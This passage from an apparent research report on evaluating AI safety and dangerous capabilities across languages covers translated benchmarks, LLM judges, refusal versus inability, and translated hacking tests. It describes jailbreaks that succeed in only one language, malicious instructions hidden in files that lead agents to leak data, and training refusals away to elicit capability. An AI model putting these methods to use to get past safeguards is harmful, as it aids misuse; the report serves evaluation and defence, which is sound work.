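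Apertus, the only model in the table built for a very wide range of languages, differed from the others. It scored 9 points higher in English on the universal questions, and on the local ones it was not far above the 25% expected from guessing, whether the questions were in English or the original language. These averages cover many languages with little text, so they don't rule out good local knowledge in a few. The higher score in English also makes Apertus's very low English arithmetic score look even more like a formatting or scoring fault, because a model with poor English would be unlikely to do better on exams translated into English than on the originals.

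Questions written directly in the target language, rather than translated, can also be faulty. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat audited MILU, a test drawn from Indian exams, and dropped 2,234 questions because they were incomplete and another 480 because a figure or passage was missing. The three models they retested each scored about 1.5 points higher on the cleaned test. In a test of how well models follow instructions, the part written directly in the language had considerably more faults than the translated part. Someone still has to check such questions, and for a low-resource language there may be few people who know both the language and the subject.

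### When the English original has leaked

If a test question and its answer are in a model's training text, the model may simply remember the answer. Translating the test may not prevent this, because a model that has memorised a question in English may recognise it in Swahili. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on the English version of a test got inflated scores on its translations. Sitaram, who co-wrote the audit, calls this indirect contamination in a set of slides titled *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*.

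The audit looked for leaks from nine datasets into seven recent models. The team had a language model paraphrase each question nine times, then checked whether the models did better on the original wording than on the paraphrases. A clear advantage suggests that a model has seen the original. The team found such an advantage in 45.5% of model-language pairs for MGSM, the translated mathematics test, and in 21.0% for its African version. The rates were much lower for newer tests, at 1.7% for Global MMLU and 1.0% for INCLUDE.

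The low figures may understate leakage. With the team's cut-off, chance alone would normally flag about 5% of clean pairings, so rates below 2% suggest that the method misses some leaks. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that it probably works worst in low-resource languages, where the paraphrases are poorer. It also seems badly suited to detecting leaks from English. A model that remembers the English question could answer the Swahili translation and all nine Swahili paraphrases equally well, so the method would find no difference.

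In their other method, a model tries to pick the exact original from a set of slightly altered copies, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For MGSM, the models picked it 44.0% of the time in English and 29.6% in other languages. For the African version, the figures were 45.7% and 15.3%. You would expect these gaps if the English originals had leaked more widely than the translations. But the method is erratic, since changing only the dataset's name in the prompt for the same 100 questions moved one model's recognition rate by 23 points.

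Leaked questions usually raise scores, so they are more likely to cause a false alarm than a false rule-out. Two exceptions matter for regional models. A model may recall the answer to a badly translated question, so evaluators who look for bad questions by checking which ones models fail would miss it. Leaks can also make English look like a model's strongest language only because the model has seen the answers in English. An evaluator who then tested the model with new questions only in English would not be testing it in its strongest language.

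WMDP's public questions have been online in English since 2024, so a translation of them is exposed to all of this. Sitaram advises against publishing a test if important decisions depend on it. For a translated test, that means keeping both the English original and the translation secret, and not passing either through a commercial service that may store it.

### Translating tools and code

Agent tasks have more parts to translate, and the parts have to match. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It comes from the third joint exercise of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies. In one strand, led by Singapore, participants tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information. They translated 156 tasks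 and 132 simulated tools into each of eight languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

A tool here is a short program that the agent can call, for example to search a list of contacts or send a payment. Programmers who work in Hindi or Korean still write much of their code in English, so translating everything would have been unrealistic. The participants agreed to translate the names of tools and variables only where local programmers would do so, or where translating them might expose a weakness. They translated the descriptions of what each tool does but not programming keywords. If they changed a person's name in a task, they were supposed to change it in the tool too.

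Translation can leave a task and its tools mismatched. Suppose the English task is to email Emily Clark, and the Hindi version changes her name to Priya Sharma. If the tool's contact list still has Emily Clark, the agent searches for Priya Sharma, finds nobody and fails. Seah and colleagues report that such mismatches occasionally made tools fail, and that some names or values changed in one language but not in another. Most countries machine-translated the material and then reviewed it by hand, but they couldn't fully test every translated tool.

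About 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong even in English, and the rate was similar in Hindi, so translation was not the main reason agents failed. The exercise tested safeguards, and human reviewers could mark a technical breakdown as impossible to assess, whereas a capability test scored by a program would count it as a lack of skill. Small errors also do more damage in agent tasks than in an exam, where each affects a single question. One untranslated file name can stop an agent that needs ten tool calls to break into a system.

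Scoring programs can have the same fault. In the Indian instruction-following test, one program was meant to count how often a given letter appeared, but it silently replaced any letter outside the basic Latin alphabet with a random Latin one and still produced a normal-looking score. The best protection is to run a known correct solution through every translated task before testing any model, because a task is broken if the correct solution fails it.

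### What school testing does about it

International school tests have dealt with these problems for decades. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares 15-year-olds across dozens of countries, recommends double translation. Two translators work independently, ideally one from an English version and one from a French version, and a third person reconciles their translations. Disagreements between the translators often reveal source text that is ambiguous or has no natural equivalent. An outside linguist then verifies the result, and each country tries the questions on a sample of pupils before the main survey. The organisers can drop or repair any question that is unusually hard or easy in one country.

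AI testers more often think of back-translation, in which a different translator puts the text back into English and someone compares it with the original. It is popular because the person comparing doesn't need to know the other language. It catches omissions and gross errors but misses much of what goes wrong in a test. The Spanish *una* comes back as "a", so the clue disappears. A stiff, word-for-word translation comes back almost perfectly because it stays close to the English. A back-translator who knows genetics may see three identical options, realise what they must have been and restore RR, Rr and rr. Language models are especially likely to do this because they tend to repair mistakes as they translate.

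A translated test is harder to trial on AI models than on pupils. PISA can find thousands of pupils who speak the language well, but there may be only a handful of capable models for Khmer, too few to detect differential item functioning reliably. Evaluators can ask human experts to take the test instead. If Khmer-speaking chemists get an easy question wrong, evaluators should check the translation first.

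### Four ways to make the test

Evaluators can produce a test in another language through machine translation, expert translation, native authoring or transcreation. Transcreation translates the test and also replaces places, institutions and other references with local equivalents, as ROK-FORTRESS does for Korea. The methods differ in cost and in how closely their results can be compared with English scores.

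| Method | Cost | Comparison with English | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Under a cent per question | Direct, where the translation is sound | Lost distinctions, text left in English, refusals, tools that don't match |
| Expert translation | Several dollars per question | The closest of the four | Foreign settings, accidental clues, stiff phrasing |
| Transcreation | Higher, because it also needs local and subject knowledge | Looser, because a new setting can change the difficulty | Details that no longer fit together, unequal substitutes |
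| Native authoring | Usually the highest | Indirect, because the questions are different | Incomplete or badly written questions, unknown difficulty |

Al Sahili and colleagues projected that machine-translating about 23,000 items would cost $97 to $145. If experts charge ten cents a word and questions are 60 words long, translating each question costs $6, and translating all of WMDP costs about $22,000 per language before anyone checks it. Cost also explains why two surveys seem to disagree about how common translation is. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of papers used untranslated material, while Uppadhyay and colleagues found that most language versions were translations. Both can be true because translation's lower cost means a translated test often covers dozens of languages, while a native-authored one covers only a few.

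When a test is meant to rule out a technical capability, expert translation is usually the best value, because the questions contain little local content and the score must be comparable with a threshold set in English. Questions written originally in the target language are worth adding where a model may have learned something from local sources that no English test covers. Transcreation makes most sense when the setting is part of the task, such as writing a message to persuade voters.

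An evaluator with a small budget should cut the number of questions before the quality of the translation. Two hundred well-translated questions give a score with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Machine-translating all 3,668 WMDP questions would reduce that to less than one point. But if a quarter of the translated questions are faulty, the score could be nine points too low, and adding more questions of the same quality would not correct it. Having two people independently translate 200 questions and a third reconcile their versions would cost roughly $3,600 at the assumed rate.

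## Can answers be graded, and refusal told apart from inability?

Even a well-translated question is useful only if testers can tell how well the model answered it. A program can grade WMDP, which is multiple-choice, and most hacking tasks. But deciding whether a laboratory protocol or a piece of propaganda would work requires reading it. Testers often leave this to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

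If the grader overlooks useful instructions in a Telugu answer, a capable model looks incapable. Evaluators can also distort the result by treating all answers without harmful content alike. A model that refuses may still have the skill, so counting its refusals as failed tasks understates its capability. Counting gibberish as safe behaviour overstates the model's safeguards, because the model hasn't refused anything and may produce harmful content once its Telugu improves.

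Most of the evidence on both errors comes from tests of safeguards, and most of the models tested were not regional. The main exception is ROK-FORTRESS, which includes four Korean models.

### How LLM judges compare with people

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Singapore-led exercise for which government bodies translated more than 6,000 prompts. It was the second joint exercise by the network whose third tested AI agents. Participants gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, jailbreaks and prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Another model judged whether each answer was acceptable (safe and relevant) and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the languages then graded the same answers.

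Human graders judged an average of 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's to be acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The Korean team found 127 cases in which a jailbreak worked in only one language because the answers differed in content, 98 of them in Korean and 29 in English.

The judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including Kiswahili, the rate was 5% or less. The amount of digital text can't explain this order, because Japanese has far more than Kiswahili. Differences between the human graders probably matter more. Most languages had few graders, and the four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. The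 rates also seem to combine different kinds of disagreement. The French team disagreed with the judge in 3% of cases about whether an answer was acceptable, but in 8% about whether it was a refusal.

The Japanese team published a full breakdown for 400 answers from each model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Number of these that the judge marked acceptable | 40 | 19 |
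| Answers that people counted as refusals | 152 | 224 |
| Number of these that the judge did not count as refusals | 85 | 74 |

The judge never marked an answer unacceptable if people had accepted it. The Japanese team considers this promising for a screening tool, but a screening tool should catch nearly all unacceptable answers, and this one missed about half. The real error rate may be higher, because the Japanese graders could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which would tend to pull their grades towards the judge's.

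In a capability test, a judge that misses harmful content misses a success. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of tasks in both English and Japanese. If the judge recognises every success in English but only 41 out of 81 in Japanese, the model will score 60% in English and about 30% in Japanese. A tester would wrongly conclude that the skill had carried over badly, because the grading alone caused the gap.

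A capability judge might do better than this, though. Disagreement most often arose when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway, and the judge often accepted these answers because of the warning. A judge that only checks whether the instructions are correct can ignore the warning. The tests were also run in early 2025, and newer judges are probably better.

Other mistakes would affect a capability test more directly. In Malay, the judge looked for an exact term and missed an answer that put the same idea in other words, which would understate capability. It also missed invented facts, which would overstate it. In Farsi, the judge recognised refusals only at the start of an answer. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt no would seem rude, so the judge missed many of them.

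Human graders had trouble with answers that were harmless only because they were bad. Some Telugu answers were so hard to read that they could pass as safe, and the Telugu grader noted that many answers were labeled "harmless" only because they were irrelevant to the question. One French answer counted as acceptable because the model misunderstood a question it was supposed to avoid and answered a different one.

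### Grading agents

Agents are harder to grade, because the judge has to follow a series of actions as well as read the final answer. In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues used two judges to grade how agents handled fraud and leaks of private information. One judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The second judge's developer claims support only for English. This time, disagreement was generally highest in low-resource languages (Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili). The two exercises used different models and tasks, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

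The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders. If an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the human graders counted this as a safeguard failure, but some judges passed the agent because it hadn't finished the task. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the human graders.

The Japanese team's results show that a judge can also be badly wrong in English. In one set of English tasks, a file or web page contained a malicious instruction that could make the agent leak information. People found that one agent handled 84% of these tasks safely, but the judge put the figure at 28%. In another set, the user made an innocent request that the agent could carry out unsafely. People passed the other agent on 28% of these tasks, while the judge passed it on 72%. Errors this large in opposite directions could cancel out in an overall score and make the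 judge look accurate. Testers therefore need to check a judge on each type of task as well as in each language.

The Farsi team also found a case of inability that looked like safety. Both agents resisted malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages better in Farsi than in English. But tools failed much more often in Farsi, partly because of how they had been translated. When agents began a harmful task, they often finished it in English but completed only part of it in Farsi. The team concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi rather than safer, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

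The overall pass rate hides this because it counts both refusing harmful tasks and completing harmless ones as passes. The Korean team recommends reporting the refusal rate separately. The French team suggests also counting how often an agent completes a harmful task in full, which is closer to a measure of capability.

### ROK-FORTRESS

Translating an American scenario into Korean leaves its setting American. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varies language and setting separately. The benchmark, from the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, has 1,235 tasks on weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Of these, 565 mention no particular country and come in English and Korean. The other 670 refer to specific places, institutions or people and come in four versions, with an American and a Korean setting in each language. Native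 Korean speakers translated the tasks and chose the local equivalents.

Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic and a list of up to seven yes-or-no questions about what the answer contains. Each question has a weight from 1 to 3, depending on how dangerous that content would be. The score for an answer is:

risk score = 100 × (total weight of the questions answered "yes") ÷ (total weight of all the questions)

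For example, if three questions have weights of 1, 2 and 3 and an answer contains the content described in the first two, it scores 50. A refusal and an attempt with nothing harmful in it both score zero, so a low score doesn't show whether the model refused or was unable to help.

Lee and colleagues tested 14 models. Five were closed (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro), and five were general-purpose open models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3). The other four were the Korean models HyperCLOVA X, Kanana 2, K-EXAONE and Solar Open.

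On the tasks that mention no country, the risk score averaged about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and it was lower for 12 of the 14 models. Moving the scenario to Korea lowered the score by about another 4 points. The language effect appeared in all four subject areas, from 7.9 points for weapons to 12.9 for leaks. This is the opposite of the usual finding that models are easier to misuse in languages other than English, though Zhang and colleagues also found that English was the least safe language for many models.

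In two of the Korean models, the effect of language also depended on the setting. When the prompt switched from English to Korean, K-EXAONE's score dropped 7.7 points less in a Korean setting than in an American one, and Kanana 2's dropped 7.0 points less. HyperCLOVA X and Solar Open showed no clear difference. So for some regional models, a translated American scenario will give a misleading estimate of how language affects their answers about their own country.

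### Why were the Korean scores lower?

Experts had written many of the prompts to get around refusals and refined them by testing them on American models, so these tactics might simply work less well after translation. To check, Lee and colleagues reduced every prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences and measured how often the models complied. The average gap between English and Korean shrank from about 10 points to 0.9.

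The two gaps are on different scales. The 10 points are a difference in how much harmful content the answers contained, while the 0.9 points are a difference in how often models complied at all. Models complied with only 9.6% of the plain requests on average, which left little room for a large gap. The small average also hides large differences between models:

| Models | Compliance in English minus compliance in Korean (points) |
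|---|---|
| Five closed models, average | +4.5 |
| Five general-purpose open models, average | −6.0 |
| HyperCLOVA X | +15.0 |
| Kanana 2 | +7.1 |
| K-EXAONE and Solar Open | Near zero |

Even with plain requests, the closed models were more cautious in Korean. The open models were less cautious, which fits the usual finding. Lee and colleagues conclude that the open models' risk scores were lower in Korean mainly because some tactics had stopped working, while the closed models have safeguards that treat Korean as a warning sign. Their explanation for the closed models is plausible but less certain, because the five models come from three companies and differ in many ways besides being open or closed.

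HyperCLOVA X had the largest drop in compliance, in the language it was built for. Lee and colleagues also cite another Korean benchmark, KSAFE-MM, on which HyperCLOVA X gave the fewest harmful answers to questions specific to Korea but refused the most. A regional model may be most capable in its main language, but if it also refuses most often in that language, a test that counts refusals as failures will underestimate its capability there.

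Some models also refused up to about twice as many of the harmless prompts in Korean as in English, so their greater caution in Korean wasn't only due to better recognition of danger.

Refusals don't explain the whole gap. When Lee and colleagues excluded them, 12 of the 14 models still had significantly lower risk scores in Korean. The models may have known less in Korean, written less precisely or misunderstood the more convoluted prompts. Any of these would mean a loss of capability in Korean, at least with those prompts. The judges may also have missed more of the harmful content in Korean. When people graded a sample of answers from five models, they found lower risk in Korean for all five, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain everything, but the risk score alone can't distinguish between the other explanations.

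### Choosing a panel of judges

Lee and colleagues did more to check their judges than the teams in the joint exercises did. Two people graded 1,489 questions about models' answers and agreed on 94% of them. The team then compared 24 judge configurations with these human grades and tried all 2,024 possible three-judge panels, using majority vote.

The accuracy measure, F1, combines the share of harmful content that a panel finds with the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are correct. The best panel for the original English prompts had an F1 of 0.882. On the Korean version with a Korean setting, the same panel's F1 fell to 0.754. If missed harmful content and incorrect "harmful" verdicts were equally common, the panel would go from finding 88% of the harmful content to 75%.

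Part of this fall is probably luck, since the panel that scores best out of 2,024 on a small sample will usually score lower on other data. But a panel of GPT-5.2, HyperCLOVA X and Solar Open did much better on the same Korean material, reaching 0.855, and the best panel for directly translated Korean also included two Korean models. Regional models may therefore be useful as judges, although these panels' scores also benefited from selecting the best of 2,024.

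For the main results, the team wanted one panel of judges that worked reasonably well on every version and chose HyperCLOVA X, o4-mini and Kimi K2. The panel's F1 ranged from 0.783 to 0.864. All three judges were also among the models tested, so each had one of the three votes on its own answers. Vij and colleagues avoided this by using a separate model as the judge.

A judge can also refuse to grade. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge but gave a verdict on only 77.4% of the material. If a judge refuses to grade the most dangerous answers, the remaining grades will understate the tested model's capability.

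### When a harmless answer is a failed one

A small study of Llama 3.1 8B, an English-centred model, shows how a safety test can end up measuring language ability. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, translated 100 requests from HarmBench into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A quarter of them asked for copyrighted text. The model reproduced song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all. Including this category would have made the model look safer in Yoruba only because its Yoruba was poor, so Gaikwad left it out.

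On the other 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in the other five languages combined. Software labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six behind the highest Yoruba rate. The study removed one confusion between safety and ability, but its Yoruba results still depend on how accurately the software labels Yoruba.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured the confusion between refusal and inability on a larger scale. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests in seven languages. None of the models was built for a low-resource language. Each request included a link to a web page, and the model had to decide whether to fetch the page before answering.

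The four smallest models, from the Qwen and Llama families, fetched the page for 62% of the English requests and for an average of 92% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. By this measure, their safeguards were much weaker in those languages. Yet once they had fetched the page, 53% of their answers in those languages were harmful, compared with 64% in English.

To find out why, the team separately asked the models to summarise in English what each request was trying to achieve. The small models got this right for 99% of English requests but only 10% to 48% of those in the four lower-resource languages. The estimated share of unusable answers rose from 8% to 22% while refusals stayed at about 25%, so the models had become less able to help but did not refuse more often.

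In another part of the study, the requests stayed in English but the models had to read a translated page and answer in its language. The team sorted the answers that the judge had not marked harmful. The table shows the percentage of these that were real refusals and the percentage in which the model blamed the language or gave an unusable answer. Most of the rest were at least partly harmful.

| Language | Small models: refused | Small models: language or quality problem | Closed models: refused | Closed models: language or quality problem |
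|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 50.5 | 36.8 | 76.6 | 17.5 |
| Hindi | 30.5 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 14.8 |
| Igbo | 8.9 | 88.9 | 81.3 | 14.2 |
| Swahili | 25.0 | 71.6 | 90.9 | 6.1 |

Most of the closed models' harmless answers were refusals, but almost none of the small models' harmless answers in Igbo were. A language model sorted the answers and no person checked its work, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Some of the vague answers counted as unusable may have been deliberate attempts to avoid helping. Even when the team stopped counting those answers as failures, language and quality problems made up 62.5% of the small models' harmless answers in Igbo and Swahili combined.

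Many regional models are about as small as these four. Their weak language may be English, in which case an English test would produce the unusable answers.

### Scoring each step separately

A model has to get through several steps to score on a dangerous task, and each can lower the result:

observed score = (1 − r) × c × k × g

Here r is the share of tasks the model refuses, c is the share of attempted tasks it understands, k is the share of understood tasks it completes successfully, and g is the share of successes that the grader marks as successes. The equation assumes that the grader never marks a failure as a success. This held for the Japanese judge, which never wrongly marked an answer unacceptable.

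Suppose a model refuses 40% of tasks, understands 80% of the rest and succeeds at 70% of those it understands, and the grader marks 75% of the successes as correct. The observed score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 25%. If the model refused nothing and the grader made no mistakes, the score would be 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. A tester who saw only the 25% score and used a 50% threshold would wrongly rule out the capability.

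Testers should correct for refusals and grading errors, because an attacker may get past the refusals, and grading errors don't change how useful an answer is to an attacker. They shouldn't correct for the model's misunderstanding of a task, because that would also hinder an attacker writing in that language. But if the model misunderstood many of the tasks, the results show little about what the model knows, and testers should try another language.

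To measure refusals, someone has to read whole answers and sort them into refusals, attempts and unusable text. To measure comprehension, testers can ask the model to restate the task, as Nawal and colleagues did. A regional model should be allowed to do this in its main language, since a bad restatement in English may only show that its English is poor. Testers should then grade success only on the tasks the model attempted.

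The ideal grader knows both the language and the subject, but for many languages there may be hardly anyone who does. A practical alternative is to translate the answers into English for an expert to grade. Nawal and colleagues tried something similar with an LLM judge. For lower-resource languages, it reached the same verdict on the original and translated answers between 72% and 95% of the time.

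If an LLM judge does most of the grading, people should grade a sample in each language without seeing the judge's grades. The sample must contain enough successes to estimate how many the judge misses. The Japanese judge caught 11 of the second model's 30 unacceptable answers, or 37%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 20% to 55%. If the model rarely succeeds, a sample of a few hundred answers can easily contain too few successes.

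Leaving out refused tasks creates another problem, because a model may refuse exactly the questions that would reveal the most. It is better to test a version without refusal training, such as the base model before it was trained to chat or an internal version trained to comply. If the weights are public, testers can also train the refusals away themselves. However, a base model may follow instructions poorly, and removing refusals can damage other abilities. Testers should therefore compare each version with the original on harmless tasks that need similar skills, in the same language. If the two score about the same on those tasks but the new version does much better on the dangerous ones, the original's refusals were hiding a capability.

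When no such version is available, testers can still report the range of success rates the model might have without refusals. If it refuses 80 of 200 tasks and succeeds at 60 of the other 120, the range is from 30%, if it would have failed every refused task, to 70%, if it would have succeeded at all of them. With a threshold of 50%, that result is inconclusive.

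## Do cyber evaluations carry over?

Hacking tests should suffer less from a change of language than any other dangerous-capability test. An agent trying to break into a server spends most of its time typing commands, reading code and interpreting error messages, which are largely the same in every country. Developers of regional models usually want them to write code, so they keep code in the training data. In the comparison of 35 models in English and Japanese, programming scores in the two languages had a correlation of 0.98.

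Grading is also easier. Most of these tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the author hides a string of characters (the flag) in a practice system and the agent has to solve a security problem to find it. A program checks whether the agent submitted the right string, so nobody has to grade an answer written in Khmer, and the agent gets no credit for making up a flag.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 professional-level tasks of this kind, taken from four hacking competitions. AI companies had widely adopted it by late 2025, according to *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025). InterCode, another common test, has 79 tasks that are much easier for models.

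### The missing Japanese and Korean results

Running the same tasks in two languages can show whether a model's hacking skill depends on language. Government institutes did this in early 2025, in a separate strand of the exercise that tested safeguards in ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes how Japan and South Korea translated the cyber tests and the UK ran them on Mistral Large, a French company's multilingual model that officially supports Japanese and Korean. On Cybench, the model had ten attempts at each task in English and ten in Korean, 800 in all, with a limit of 100 messages per attempt. Japan also compared Cybench results in Japanese and English.

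Neither country's institute appears to have published the comparison. The network's summary gives no scores, and the full report by Vij and colleagues covers only safeguards. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* links to that report and to the report on the following exercise, which doesn't include the comparison either. Korea AISI's slides list Cybench as one of the tests but give only general lessons about translation and grading.

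The results might not have been conclusive anyway. Two open models that the institutes tested later in 2025 succeeded in only about 8% and 10% of their attempts at Cybench. If Mistral Large did about as well, its English score was equivalent to solving four of the 40 tasks. A success rate a quarter lower in Korean would then have meant solving one task fewer, a difference that could easily be luck. A test this hard can miss a language gap because the model solves so few tasks even in English.

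### How much do translated instructions matter?

The best published evidence on agents comes from *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025), a set of 805 tasks translated from English into 11 languages. None of the tasks measures hacking skill, but some require similar abilities. In its SWE-Bench tasks, an agent has to fix bugs in real software projects, and running the software's tests shows whether it succeeded. Its MATH tasks are difficult mathematics problems, and its GAIA tasks are questions that an assistant has to research using documents and other tools.

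The team translated only the instructions and left the code, documents and tools unchanged. This is realistic for hacking, because someone who instructs an agent in Hindi would still be attacking systems that run on English commands. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved when every agent used GPT-5-mini, an English-centred model.

| Language | GAIA | MATH | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.3 | 82 | 32 |
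| Arabic | 45.5 | 77 | 29 |
| Chinese | 46.7 | 84 | 31 |
| German | 48.8 | 83 | 33 |
| Hebrew | 49.7 | 83 | 32 |
| Hindi | 43.4 | 79 | 30 |
| Italian | 46.3 | 83 | 34 |
| Japanese | 50.9 | 81 | 29 |
| Korean | 43.0 | 77 | 35 |
| Portuguese | 46.1 | 81 | 33 |
| Russian | 44.2 | 81 | 34 |
| Spanish | 43.3 | 83 | 29 |

The agent's average score was 9 points lower outside English on GAIA, but less than a point lower on MATH and SWE-Bench. The SWE-Bench sample has only 100 tasks, so differences of 3 points between languages are probably noise. On GAIA, the amount of text available in a language doesn't explain the size of the drop, since the agent did worse in Spanish than in Hebrew.

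Hofman and colleagues think the drop depends on how much of the input is translated. GAIA tasks are nearly all ordinary prose, while SWE-Bench tasks are mostly code. Four tests are too few to establish this, but two further checks support it. The GAIA agent lost only about a point on average on the mathematics problems, so its design wasn't the cause. The team also looked at tasks that agents solved only in English. The GAIA agent's first plan matched the instructions best in English in 86% of these cases, compared with 25% for the software agent, so the GAIA agent was evidently going wrong when it first read the question.

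Cybench should behave more like SWE-Bench than GAIA, because its instructions are short and the rest is code and command output. But a short instruction may contain a detail the agent needs. One English InterCode task gave the wrong ending for a file name, and Seah and colleagues found that this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A translator could cause similar failures by changing a file name. In the Hindi fraud tests, an agent failed one task because it translated Hindi names into English when the tool needed an exact match.

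Some of the loss is also easy to recover. In an earlier run with OpenAI's o1 model, the GAIA score fell from 47% in English to an average of 36% in the other languages. Machine-translating the prompts back into English first raised that average to 42%. An attacker can do this too, so testers should include prompt translation among their elicitation methods.

MAPS also includes a security test, in which attacks succeeded 33% of the time in English and 47% on average in other languages. This test measures safeguards, or how easily someone can make an agent misbehave, rather than how well the agent can hack.

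None of this shows what happens in a language with as little text as Khmer, or with a regional model. A model with weak English might understand instructions in Khmer but struggle with an English error message, which would also hinder an attacker using the model.

### How agents fail in English

A hacking agent can score low for reasons that have little to do with its knowledge of security. The cyber part of the third joint exercise, which Seah and colleagues also describe, examined how and why agents failed. It seems to have run only in English, since the report lists nine languages for the fraud and privacy tests but none for the hacking tests, and the hacking prompts it quotes are in English.

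The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran Cybench and InterCode on two open models, labelled Model E and Model F. Each model had ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and could run commands and Python programs.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on InterCode | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Success rate on Cybench | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Failed Cybench attempts that reached the token limit | about 81% | 19% |
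| Failed attempts in which the agent gave up | under 10% | about 40% |
| Attempts in which the agent kept repeating its reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Attempts in which the agent called a tool that didn't exist | 2% | 33% |

The success rates come from runs with a slightly higher temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, than the other figures.

Doubling Model E's budget to 5 million tokens barely improved its Cybench score, although it had seemed to need more tokens. It spent most of the extra tokens repeating itself without making progress. Both models made nearly all their gains before reaching a million tokens.

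Model F gave up much more often than Model E, typically after judging a task too hard. This probably had little effect on its Cybench score, since Model E kept going and scored only slightly higher. Asking Model F to reason step by step made it give up somewhat less often but didn't raise its score. But giving up early could make a stronger model score far below its actual ability. A regional model trained mainly for conversation may have learned to apologise and stop when something goes wrong, and it might do this more readily in one language than in another.

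Calls to invented tools would be a bigger worry with a regional model. An agent has to write each tool call in an exact format, and models learn this from training examples that are probably mostly in English. Continued pretraining on ordinary Tamil text could make a model worse at writing tool calls without affecting what it knows about security. Most of Model F's calls worked, and it made errors in more than half of its calls on only 6% of tasks. A model that made this many errors on most tasks would score near zero regardless of its security skills.

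Some failures came from faults in the test environment rather than from the model. A keyword search found signs of these faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of Model E's failed cases on InterCode and 40% of Model F's. Both models failed one task on all ten attempts, apparently because the practice system couldn't download a file that was available online. A more capable model might have found a way round some of these faults, so they may not lower every model's score equally.

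An automated scan also marked about 95% of failed attempts as containing false or unjustified statements. An LLM judge might have believed some of these statements, but they did not affect the flag check.

### Why several attempts matter

Models are inconsistent at hacking. On InterCode, Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so on 45. An attacker usually needs only one success, so the average success rate understates the danger. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

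P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Repeated attempts also shrink the gap between languages. Suppose a model solves a task 20% of the time in English and 10% of the time in Tamil. With ten attempts, its chance of at least one success is 89% in English and 65% in Tamil. With 30 attempts, the chances are nearly 100% and 96%. A tester who compares average success rates will see a larger language gap than an attacker who can keep trying would face.

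More attempts don't help if the model misreads the task every time, because its chance of success on each attempt is then zero. Testers should look separately at tasks that the model sometimes solves in English but never in the other language, since a bad translation is one likely cause of those failures.

### Stronger models need larger budgets

Models E and F are weak by the standards of late 2026. LLM Stats' *CyBench* leaderboard gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a score of 100% on Cybench. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also solved almost all of the longest hacking tasks in the institute's own set, which take experts eight hours or more, with only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Both models beat the trend that the institute had estimated in February 2026, in which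 the length of task models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on whole networks, though nobody was defending the networks. Developers have released stronger models since.

Cybench can therefore no longer show which leading model is best at hacking. It could still be useful for testing a small regional model, which might score anywhere from zero to very high depending on how its developers built it.

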